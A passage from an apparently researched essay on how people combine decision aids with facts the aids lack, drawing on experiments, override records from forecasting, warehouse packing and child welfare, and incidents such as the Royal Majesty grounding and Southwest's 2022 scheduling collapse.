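The reminders did change how people reached their answers. Among the 172 participants with more experience of browsing homes, reminders made predictions depend much more on a combination of the model's figure and the missing features. Without reminders, some experienced participants more or less ignored the model. One who had seen only the first notice gave the model's missing information as a reason. A participant with reminders described nearly the method that would have worked for the baker. This participant started from the model's price, assumed that it took "an average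 stance" on the features it lacked, and adjusted the price up or down.

Among the 492 less experienced participants, the single notice seems to have increased error. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. The evidence for the increase is weak. The estimate is 0.035 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.018, which is at the edge of significance. Each participant made 12 predictions, and one person's errors tend to resemble each other, but the published analysis allows for differences between houses and not between participants. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger. This experiment does not establish that such a notice makes novices less accurate, but designers should test for that possibility.

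The notices were much more specific than the general one the Hamburg pilots heard. Holstein and colleagues could highlight the three missing features because they had removed them.

### Facts the model has partly counted

The three missing features differed in usefulness. Adding the rating of material and finish raised the model's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and adding the number of bathrooms raised it by nearly 5 more. The type of heating added less than 1 point, even though it predicts price well by itself, because other features already carried most of the same information. Someone who takes the model's price and then adds the full value of good heating therefore counts part of that value twice.

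The baker could make the same mistake. If the market came every Saturday and the software used the day of the week, its Saturday forecast would already include the usual crowd, so adding 60 customers would be wrong. A list of the software's inputs would not warn her, because "market" would be missing from it whether or not the forecast accounted for the market. She would need to ask whether something on the list stands in for it.

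Holstein and colleagues saw no double counting of this kind, but ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants had little reason to think that heating mattered. Professionals do seem to neglect such overlap. In a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two, according to the abstract quoted in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes the same neglect in a mathematical model of a person who has private information and receives a recommendation. One of the two main forces in that model is how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

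Overlap is a smaller concern for an event like the closure of Hamburg. The aid's other inputs that day contain almost no information about how full Hanover is, so a crew that lowers its rating of Hanover because of traffic counts almost nothing twice.

The same person can underuse a decision aid, as the radiologists did, and at other times follow it too closely, as participants in the demand task sometimes did. The baker gives the software too little weight on most days and too much on the market day, and a study that averaged over all her days would mainly detect the underuse. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) also found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions in a fact-checking experiment. They attribute this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

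Both studies propose dividing cases between AI and people. Under the radiology study's proposal, most cases would go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI help. Agarwal and Moehring would automate the cases in which the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would see its prediction. In their experiment, showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond that division of labour.

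This rule could work well where the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It is dangerous for an aid that leaves out a factor, because the aid's confidence may not fall when that factor changes. The rule could then take the decision away from the crew when they could have learned something the software could not.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have also studied what people do when a model is given cases unlike its training data. This is a different problem, because the person need not have any fact that the model lacks. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI*, give the example of a model trained on older defendants that then has to predict whether younger ones will reoffend. The model is given each defendant's age, but it was not trained on people of that age.

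The experiments used two reoffending datasets and a task in which people identified someone's profession from a short biography. On familiar cases, people with AI help tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks people with AI help occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone.

A smaller gap does not by itself show that people spotted the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80 per cent of familiar yes-or-no cases and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and a participant rejects its answer at random one time in five. She will be right in 68 per cent of the familiar cases, 12 points below the model, and in 56 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, only 4 points below, because more of the answers she rejects there are wrong.

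Agreement with the model's wrong answers is more informative. In the reoffending tasks, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the case was unfamiliar to the model, which suggests some ability to catch errors. But they also agreed with the model less often overall on those cases, so general doubt could explain part of the drop. In the biography task, people agreed with the model more often overall on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues' results therefore do not support a general rule that people become more careful on cases unfamiliar to the model.

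They also let some participants change the inputs and see how the prediction changed. These participants were more likely to find the assistance useful in the reoffending tasks, but their decisions were no better, and they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race. Such a tool covers only factors already in the model, as did the criteria that the Hamburg pilots could edit.

Chiang and Yin (2021) also used house prices to study people's reliance on a model under the same kind of shift. Holstein and colleagues cite this study among several suggesting that simple prompts, such as a warning that a case may be unfamiliar to the model, could help people use the model better. Such a warning depends on unusual inputs, so it would not help with a case like Hanover.

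### Having to think of the fact

Participants in the photograph experiment could see the information the model lacked when they made each estimate. So could the people in Holstein and colleagues' study, who saw the missing features in a short table next to the model's prediction. Unlike both groups, the pilots in the Hamburg scenario had to wonder whether something might be missing, think of what it could be, and find someone to ask.

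People must think of a relevant fact and then use it well, so the success rates of the two steps multiply. If people think of the fact half the time and use it well in 80 per cent of those cases, it improves 40 per cent of their decisions. Using it well every time would raise this to 50 per cent, while thinking of it three-quarters of the time would raise it to 60 per cent. Experiments that give people the fact can improve only the second step, but for a factor like traffic, the first may well be the weaker one.

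People in the house-pricing task also get better feedback than pilots do. Seeing the true price of each of twelve houses straight away is a very good way to learn what a bathroom is worth. Most pilots have carried out few diversions, if any, and a crew that diverts to one airport does not find out how things would have gone at another.

The stakes were also low. Holstein and colleagues paid participants $6, plus another $6 to the most accurate tenth. The photograph experiment paid £5, plus £1 to the top tenth. Most participants were members of the public, although many had browsed homes for sale. Professionals with more at stake might try harder and better judge how much weight to give a fact the model lacks. But the radiologists also combined the information badly, which suggests that expertise does not remove the problem.

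Private information at work is often harder to state precisely than a finish rating of 8 out of 10. A doctor, for example, may have only an impression of a patient. Holstein and colleagues warn that asking experts to put such impressions into words can lead them to use criteria that are easier to state but less reliable. A form with a box for "anything the system has missed" could have that effect.

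### Language models as advisers

Users of a language model have to decide what to mention, which brings these conversations closer to the situation at work. Unlike the airport aid, a language model may be able to take into account a fact that no designer anticipated, but only if the user supplies it or the model prompts for it.

Users often leave out facts that matter. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice systems in China, 16 undergraduates read the claims and facts of real civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote a request for advice from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6 per cent of the details that experts considered key to the dispute. The eight without legal training included 68.1 per cent, although their requests were almost as long.

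The comparison suggests that people omit facts partly because they don't realise the facts matter. But law students may also find legal details easier to remember, so the design cannot separate this explanation from a difference in memory. People with a real dispute know their own case better than someone who has read about it for two minutes, but they may be no better at guessing which parts are legally important.

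Real conversations contain the same kind of omission. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions that people put to chatbots, describes a user who asked how to lower a laboratory value. The user knew from the beginning that a clinician had called the cause genetic and said that nothing could be done about it, but mentioned this only later. Until then, any advice the chatbot gave could be useless to this user even if it was sound for most people.

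Language models often fail to make up for such gaps. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that they silently fill in missing intentions and constraints instead of asking about them, and attributes this to training methods that reward direct answers. The paper tests models with a simulated user who reveals a hidden detail only in response to a matching question. This is a fair test of whether a model asks, but it is weaker evidence of what real people would do, since the simulated user always has the complete request at hand and never misunderstands the question.

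*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise ambiguity to some extent when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but rarely asked for clarification when they had to answer the same questions. Giving them retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. If this carries over to other advice, a model that has just looked up Hanover's weather and runway might be less likely to ask what else is going on there.

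A question can be incomplete without looking ambiguous. For example, "Which airport near Hamburg suits this aircraft?" is clear but leaves out the traffic. *First Ask Then Answer* (2025) criticises methods that ask questions only when they detect an ambiguity, and proposes that the model always begin with a checklist of questions that an expert would want answered. A checklist could bring up a factor that the user had forgotten, which none of the displays in the pilot experiment could do, but only if the model included the right question.

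Clarifying questions from a model may also make people less careful with its answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that when a language model asked such questions before answering, users engaged less with the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it was wrong. Their general trust in the model did not change. The researchers had suspected that the exchange might make users feel better understood. Users might also reasonably take a series of sensible questions as a sign that the model has covered what matters.

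If a model's questions covered fuel, weather and runway length but not traffic, a crew could therefore be less likely to think of traffic than if they had been asked nothing. None of these studies tests that directly. An experiment could give real users a decisive fact, show them good questions from the model about everything else, and count how often the fact still affects their final decision.

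## Records of overrides at work

Employers' records can show how often staff override a decision aid, but they rarely show whether doing so was wise. If a crew rejects the aid's recommendation of Hanover, flies to Berlin and lands safely, the log contains an override and a safe landing. It would look the same whether a controller had told the crew that Hanover was full or the captain simply preferred Berlin. There is also no record of how the flight to Hanover would have gone.

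Comparing overrides with other decisions can mislead, because people tend to override in unusual cases. Suppose a warehouse packer who follows her instructions needs 60 seconds for an ordinary order and 100 for an awkward one. If she overrides the instructions only on awkward orders, and saves ten seconds on each awkward order, her overrides will average 90 seconds and her other orders 60. A manager who compares these averages will wrongly conclude that overriding adds 30 seconds.

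Researchers have found several partial ways round these problems:

| Setting | How researchers judge the overrides | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | Compare the software's forecast and the planner's with actual sales | Why the planner changed the forecast |
| Child-welfare hotline | Compare decisions made with wrong scores with the scores workers should have seen | How children fared if nobody investigated |
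| Warehouse packing | Randomly assign orders to software that anticipates overrides | Whether a particular override was sensible |
| Retail pricing | Block some overrides and compare the results | The value of overrides that they never considered blocking |

### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

Overrides of forecasts are the easiest to assess, because both the software's forecast and the planner's can be compared with actual sales. For *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from three manufacturers and a retailer. Software forecast each product's sales from its past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met and could change the forecast, for example to allow for a promotion. The manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their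 forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14 per cent in one product group and 8 per cent in another.

The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of sales. If customers buy 100 units, a forecast of 120 has an error of 20 per cent. The means exclude the most extreme values.

| Change to the forecast | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
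|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering forecasts made them more accurate at both the manufacturers and the retailer. Raising them roughly doubled the retailer's error. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the mean, probably because a minority of very bad changes caused most of the damage.

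A change to a forecast can make it worse by going in the wrong direction or too far in the right one. Suppose the software forecasts 100 and customers buy 110. Raising the forecast to 115 cuts the error from 10 to 5, but raising it to 150 increases the error to 40. A change in the right direction improves the forecast only if it is less than twice the change needed.

Half of the retailer's increases went the wrong way and another third overshot, so 83 per cent of the forecasts it raised ended up too high, compared with 66 per cent at the manufacturers. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism. The evidence of optimism is much weaker for lowered forecasts, because 46 per cent of the manufacturers' and 54 per cent of the retailer's were still too high, which is close to an even split. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues,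 2009), also reports that increases were less likely than reductions to improve accuracy and more often went the wrong way.

Some caution about the reductions is sensible, because they may look better than they were. If a planner cuts a forecast and the company then runs out of stock, it cannot sell any more, so the low sales figure will seem to confirm the cut.

### Large changes and habitual ones

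Planners who made a large change were more likely to be right about the direction. A change counted as large if it was larger than the median for changes in the same direction at the same organisation.

| Change | Right direction, manufacturers | Right direction, retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small reduction | 63% | 77% |
| Large reduction | 79% | 82% |

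Fildes and colleagues used the size of a planner's change to the forecast to indicate how reliable the planner's information was. A planner who has just heard that a major customer is leaving will cut the forecast sharply, while one with a vague impression will make a small change. They found that large changes did more for accuracy than small ones, but that the upward bias tended to grow with the size of the change. A large change is therefore better evidence that the planner has relevant information than that the planner has judged its effect correctly.

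Many of the smaller changes look like habit. The food manufacturer changed 92 per cent of its forecasts, but special events are unlikely to have affected nearly every product nearly every month. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners often change a forecast because they believe the software "has not got it right".

They were sometimes right about that. For the products whose forecasts the retailer changed, repeating the last sales figure would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners. Changes in the same direction as the latest movement in sales produced the largest gains. Planners who made these changes may have had no private information and just reacted faster than the software to figures it already had.

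### Anticipating and blocking overrides

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where packers follow software instructions on which items to put in which box and in what order. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, which increased packing time. The researchers distinguish information deviations, in which the packer has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution, from complexity deviations, which come from a packer's reluctance to carry out a complicated instruction exactly.

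The researchers then designed an algorithm that anticipated these departures, and randomly assigned orders to it or to Alibaba's original one. Among packages for which departures were likely, the departure rate fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The accepted manuscript, *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021), gives slightly different rates, 29.5 and 23.8 per cent, for switching to a larger box.

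Random assignment spreads awkward orders evenly between the two algorithms, which removes the distortion in the example of the 100-second orders. It shows that the new algorithm worked better, but not that the packers were wrong to depart from the old one. The usual algorithms are designed mainly to fill boxes efficiently and leave out the effort of packing, which a packer takes into account when choosing a larger box because the items barely fit. Larger boxes save time but cost more to buy and ship.

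Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues stopped some overrides from taking effect. In their first experiment, an algorithm set the prices of 32,000 products in 12 countries, and staff could propose different prices. Blocking some of these proposals improved results on average. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers considered blocking only proposals that they expected to do worse than others, so the experiment cannot show that overrides did harm overall. The proposals they left out may include most of those based on good private information. The experiment does suggest that a company can identify some poor overrides before they take effect.

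### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at the child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool from public records. It reflects how likely a child is to be the subject of another report or to end up living away from home. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the hotline, says that workers are always free to treat the score as one part of a wider view of the risk. But if the score for living away from home reaches 18, a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate.

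During part of the tool's early use, workers sometimes saw wrong scores because a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the true values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed and correct scores for 11,802 referrals. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 per cent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations also supported these decisions, as the county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

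The workers had advantages that the Hamburg pilots lacked. They could still see the correct records on their own screens, they had heard the call, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Their tool also had wrong inputs rather than an omitted factor. They probably had not discovered the fault, since De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They may have judged the call and the records for themselves and reached a better answer without suspecting that the score was wrong.

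*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a stricter reanalysis by the same researchers, took account of the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It covered 10,946 referrals with the tool and 12,680 from before its introduction. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated cases as for correctly scored cases with the same true score. Ignoring the tool would not by itself produce this gap, because the two groups have the same true score. Fogliato and colleagues explain the gap by showing that the fault did not occur at random and that the underestimated cases were probably riskier. A false zero distorts the score most when a family has a long record, and a worker would notice a long record.

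There is much less evidence on scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool flagged for a supervisor's approval, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. The reanalysis had just 41 mistaken flags, and a rate of 57 per cent in a group that small has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Fogliato and colleagues compared the same kind of case with similar unflagged cases. Workers seemed more likely to investigate if they saw a mistaken flag (p = 0.02, short of the researchers' threshold of 0.01), and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Both comparisons could be right, because workers may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones but still followed them too often. A flag also made a case harder to close, so a worker could follow it without trusting the score.

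Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern, according to research by Bushway and others that Fogliato and colleagues describe. Human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low. Experience and discretion evidently do not guarantee that people will correct errors in both directions.

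All these child welfare results depend partly on an outcome that exists only for investigated cases. If workers wrongly dismissed a report, there was no investigation to reveal the mistake. Even an offer of services is another employee's judgement, not a direct measure of a child's safety.

### What the workers knew

The score omits some of the facts that workers use. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed staff at the same hotline, nine call screeners and four supervisors in all. In one case with a low score, the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and the workers decided to investigate. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because of the father's record, but the workers overrode it because a screener knew that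 he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

Workers also asked why a fact was in the records. Repeated reports raise the score, and workers believed that some came from separated parents who kept reporting each other. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the present. This worker gave less weight to a fact the model already counted, rather than adding one it lacked.

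Such judgements may help explain why workers' decisions differed less by race than the scores did. According to Fogliato and colleagues, relying on the score alone would have led to investigations in 66 per cent of cases involving Black children and 51 per cent of other cases. When workers decided, the rates were 62 and 53 per cent. The smaller gap does not by itself show that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

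Kawakami and colleagues did not measure whether the overrides were right. Some overrides were based on a misunderstanding of the tool. The tool has included broad categories of allegation since 2018, but some workers thought the allegation had little or no effect on the score. Several believed larger families always score higher, although a larger number of children lowers the score. A worker who raises her estimate because of an allegation that the score already reflects may count it twice.

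An override may also reflect a different goal. The tool predicts events over two years, whereas workers mostly ask whether a child is safe now. One supervisor saw no reason for a high score when the only complaint was that a teenager had missed school. Her judgment of the immediate danger and the tool's two-year prediction may both have been right.

Acceptance is just as hard to interpret, because the log doesn't show whether workers who accepted a score actually agreed with it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the highest scores, and some workers said this pressure sometimes led them to accept a score against their own judgement.

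### Unusual products and local knowledge

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports that managers can improve forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there is little past data or much uncertainty. For example, a model has little sales data on a product launched last month, but a manager may remember how a similar one sold. The paper also reports that overrides can do harm when other people pressure the manager or when the manager's incentives conflict with accuracy.

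Research on pricing has similar findings, at least for unusual sales. Fogliato and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that salespeople can add value when a business customer needs an individual quotation with unique or complex features. The software may do better on more routine prices. Columbia Business School describes an analysis which estimated, without a trial, that a company could have earned up to 27 per cent more with centrally optimised prices for each market than it did by letting staff adjust prices locally.

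In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how letting merchants override the software affected profit at a car spare-parts retailer, since merchants might have private information. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that companies should reconsider the value of this power, but the experiment also suggests that its effect may vary between groups of cases.

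Overrides that look like mistakes can have sensible reasons. Store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) kept postponing orders that the software recommended and rushing to place orders that it did not. The researchers treat such departures as a possible result of behavioural biases. But Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier study by Van Donselaar and others in which managers considered the cost of handling goods in the shop, a cost that the ordering software left out. A manager who delays a delivery until more staff are on duty may do worse on the software's measure of inventory and still save the company money. Researchers who have only the order dates cannot tell that manager from one who is procrastinating.

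### Using reasons to find a missing factor

A written reason can settle such questions and help developers see what their model lacks. Suppose an aid makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and users override 500 of them for various reasons. An omitted factor makes 20 other recommendations unusable, and users notice and override half of them. The total rises from 500 to 510, but it could easily vary by 20 from year to year by chance, so nobody looking at it would see a problem. They would be much more likely to spot ten notes that all mention an airport full of diverted flights.

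Developers would then have to work out what sort of problem each note describes. These examples are invented, though some resemble the cases above:

| Reason the user gives | Likely problem | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Hanover is full of diverted flights" | The model has no data on traffic | Add an input, or prompt users to check |
| "The father is on this file by mistake" | An input is wrong | Correct the record and look for similar errors |
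| "He skips school, but he is safe at home" | The user and the tool have different goals | Decide which goal the tool should serve |
| "Sales feel strong this month" | Possibly optimism or habit | Check whether such changes have improved past forecasts |

The check in the last row is possible whenever the outcome is known for both options. A company could group its forecast changes by reason and find, for instance, that planners improve forecasts when they know of a promotion but make them worse when they rely on a feeling. It could then encourage changes based on known promotions without banning those based on a feeling.

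Evidence that organisations learn from reasons in this way is limited. In Allegheny County, staff who override one of the highest scores have to write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted to make people reflect, and the explanation also gave staff a chance to report possible errors. The workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed found the task tedious and did not know whether anyone used what they wrote. Some had stopped offering feedback after receiving replies that only explained why the score was right.

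The county added the categories of allegation in 2018 because workers wanted the score to reflect them. Staff had clearly identified a missing factor and developers acted on it, although the written explanations may have played no part. The new categories captured only some of what workers knew. For example, a screener can select "Caregiver Substance Abuse" but cannot enter that the caller may be reporting out of revenge.

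Alibaba's experiment provides stronger evidence that data on overrides can improve a tool, because the researchers tested the revised algorithm on randomly assigned orders. They revised it using predictions of where packers would depart from the instructions. This method suits departures frequent enough to form a pattern. A rare event such as the closure of Hamburg may produce only one or two overrides, and a note from the crew is then far more useful than a statistical prediction.

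Some employers try to prevent overrides. According to Shopifreaks' newsletter summary, *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers complained that staffing software lacked the context they had on the warehouse floor and recommended staff cuts after a brief slowdown in packages. Amazon called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" in a planning document. The account is second-hand and does not establish that the managers' choices were better. But if enforcement stops managers from overriding the software, Amazon also loses information about what the software overlooks.

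Even a well-kept log of override reasons contains only what users noticed. The pilots who chose Hanover because they never thought of traffic would have had no override to explain. To find such cases, developers would also have to examine accepted recommendations that turned out badly, such as flights that Hanover refused. Workers who accept a recommendation under pressure also leave no explanation, unless the software lets them record doubts when they accept.

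## Incidents in which the missing factor mattered

Accident investigators start with cases that override logs leave out, in which people accepted a system's output with bad results. In some of these incidents, the system gave no sign that it had failed, and nobody checked. In others, everyone could see the problems, but there were too many for the staff to handle. Some of the systems acted by themselves instead of only advising, so they are similar to decision aids but not the same.

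### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were in the Boston shipping lanes, 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose cable.

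The autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS satellite receiver. Satellite positions account for wind and current because they show when a ship has drifted off its track. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only speed and heading. That estimate left out wind and current, which pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot, or 17 miles over some 34 hours.

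To detect bad positions, the autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same speed and heading data. They agreed almost exactly all the way to the shoal, so the alarm did not sound.

Unlike the aid in the Hamburg case, this equipment detected a problem. The receiver chirped for one second, displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, and marked its data as invalid. But it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installer had not connected it to an external alarm. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields, and had not programmed the autopilot to check for the "invalid" mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other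 devices would check. The NTSB called this a "silent" failure, despite the receiver's warning.

The officers had many other chances to notice:

| When | What could have alerted them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Whole voyage | The letters on the receiver's display | Copied positions from the same display onto the chart every hour |
| Whole voyage | Loran-C, a separate receiver that uses radio stations on land | Made no deliberate cross-checks, according to NTSB |
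| About 18:45 | A radar target where they expected the first buoy of the shipping lanes | Took it for that buoy, though it was probably another one about 15 miles away |
| After 20:30 | Lookouts' reports of a yellow light and several high red lights | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| About 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master that they had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout's report of blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing |

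A depth alarm could have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it at its harbour setting of zero. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found that their position readings differed by about a mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship was, since the NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C was faulty.

The second officer explained that he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and perhaps the radar had not picked it up. This is backward reasoning under real conditions, because he started from the position on the display and found a reason why the sea did not match it. The hourly plotting that the master required could not correct him. It was not an independent check, since the officers took their coordinates from the GPS receiver.

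At about 22:20 the ship veered unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar with a longer range, and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The master had found the danger in less than five minutes, using equipment that had been available all evening. The crew failed because they did not suspect a problem; they probably still had the skill to navigate without the display. All four officers were on their first ship with an integrated bridge system.

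Earlier failures may have made this one harder to catch. The GPS signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the loud alarm, and the crew had worked out how to deal with that. The NTSB suggests that they came to depend on the alarm instead of reading the receiver's display, and perhaps learned to ignore the small letters because they had seen them so often. A steady map and no alarm would then have looked like good evidence that the position was right.

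Within two months, the NTSB had urged shipping organisations and manufacturers to warn operators of similar ships. STN Atlas changed how its system reads position data and took steps to exclude receivers that can switch to dead reckoning. The NTSB also recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, formal training, and automatic comparison of independent receivers. Comparing GPS with Loran-C could have detected the drift because the two do not share inputs.

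### A missing alert and a closed road

When software alerts users only to problems, the absence of an alert can also mislead them. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert that warned prescribers when a patient was receiving more than one anticoagulant, a drug that reduces blood clotting. The alert took into account both the drugs and their routes, but a general setting suppressed it whenever two drugs were given by different routes. A prescriber could therefore order anticoagulant injections for a patient already taking anticoagulant tablets without seeing an alert, although the combination was likely to be inappropriate.

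The setting was sensible for many other drugs. For example, a patient can safely use antifungal ketoconazole shampoo while taking ketoconazole tablets. The software could not distinguish drugs that are safe to take by two routes at once from drugs that are not. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* recommends setting the rule for each drug instead of once for the whole record system.

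Another alert in the same series appeared when it was not needed. It warned of a heart rhythm disturbance when patients were using certain antibiotic eye drops, although those antibiotics carry that risk only when they act on the whole body. Hospitals that rely on complaints will tend to find unnecessary alerts before missing ones, because prescribers can see a needless warning but not an absent one.

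There is a larger collection of incidents from road navigation. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) assembled 158 detailed news reports of separate catastrophic incidents involving personal navigation technology. The reports show that such incidents recur, but they cannot be used to calculate the risk per journey, because journalists do not report uneventful trips and probably miss many minor accidents.

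*Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, published by the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded research on such incidents, gives two milder examples. In Herisau, drivers looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road that is closed to vehicles, and residents have reported dangerous turning manoeuvres. In San Bernardino, navigation systems send Easter holiday traffic off a congested motorway and into the surrounding villages, until local people cannot get through. The residents of both places may not be using the navigation system, so its ordinary records of completed and abandoned routes may not include their complaints.

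SNSF reports that the research team favours giving drivers more personal responsibility. That could work in Herisau, where a driver can see that the road is steep and made of gravel. It would help less in San Bernardino, where a driver leaving the motorway cannot see how many others have received the same directions, and the quiet village road may look like a good choice until they all arrive. The company that issues the directions is better placed to count the cars it is diverting, and could prepare for the congestion, which returns every Easter.

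### Southwest Airlines runs out of time to update its records

In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 16,700 flights and stranded two million passengers, according to KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress*. The airline's chief operating officer told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the crew scheduling software never stopped working (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

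That software matches pilots and flight attendants to flights that need a crew, using a record of where each crew is supposed to be. A winter storm made the record useless in stages:

1. Between 21 and 23 December, Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at Denver and later at Chicago Midway. A quarter of its flight crews start and end their work at those two airports.
2. Crews usually work in three-day blocks. If a crew cannot take its first flight, its later flights have no crew either, unless it can catch up.
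3. As the storm moved east, communication between departments deteriorated. The airline began to cancel flights one after another shortly before departure, instead of in batches well in advance.
4. Schedulers could not enter all the resulting changes in time. Without current records, the software could not find crews for the uncovered flights.

This was a problem of out-of-date records, but the designers had also left out a function that the storm made essential, which was repairing a large backlog of broken crew schedules at once. Watterson acknowledged that the airline needed to add it.

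Staff reassigned crews where they could, and colleagues from elsewhere in the company volunteered to help. Watterson attributes the recovery to a decision on 26 December to cancel two-thirds of the flights for the next three days. This gave the airline time to move crews and aircraft to where it needed them, and it returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

Southwest then expanded its reserve of scheduling staff, gave crews better ways to report electronically, and improved a dashboard that warns of approaching trouble. Watterson said that an outage of a federal aviation notice system in January had tested some of these measures. The Spokesman-Review's *‘We messed up’ in holiday travel meltdown* reports that Southwest was not due to install the software fix until the day after the February hearing, so the January outage could not have tested it.

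The airline's account is also disputed. Watterson stressed that the weather was worse than forecast. The president of the pilots' union told the same hearing that management had failed to prepare for the storm, modernise its systems or listen to employees, according to Fox Business' *Southwest exec grilled on Christmas debacle*. Both men had an interest in who was blamed. But other airlines recovered their schedules, as KSL notes, so the weather can't be the whole explanation.

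### Waymo's requests for confirmation

Unlike most decision aids, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars makes the decisions and sometimes requests a check from a person. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and may also request confirmation before going ahead.

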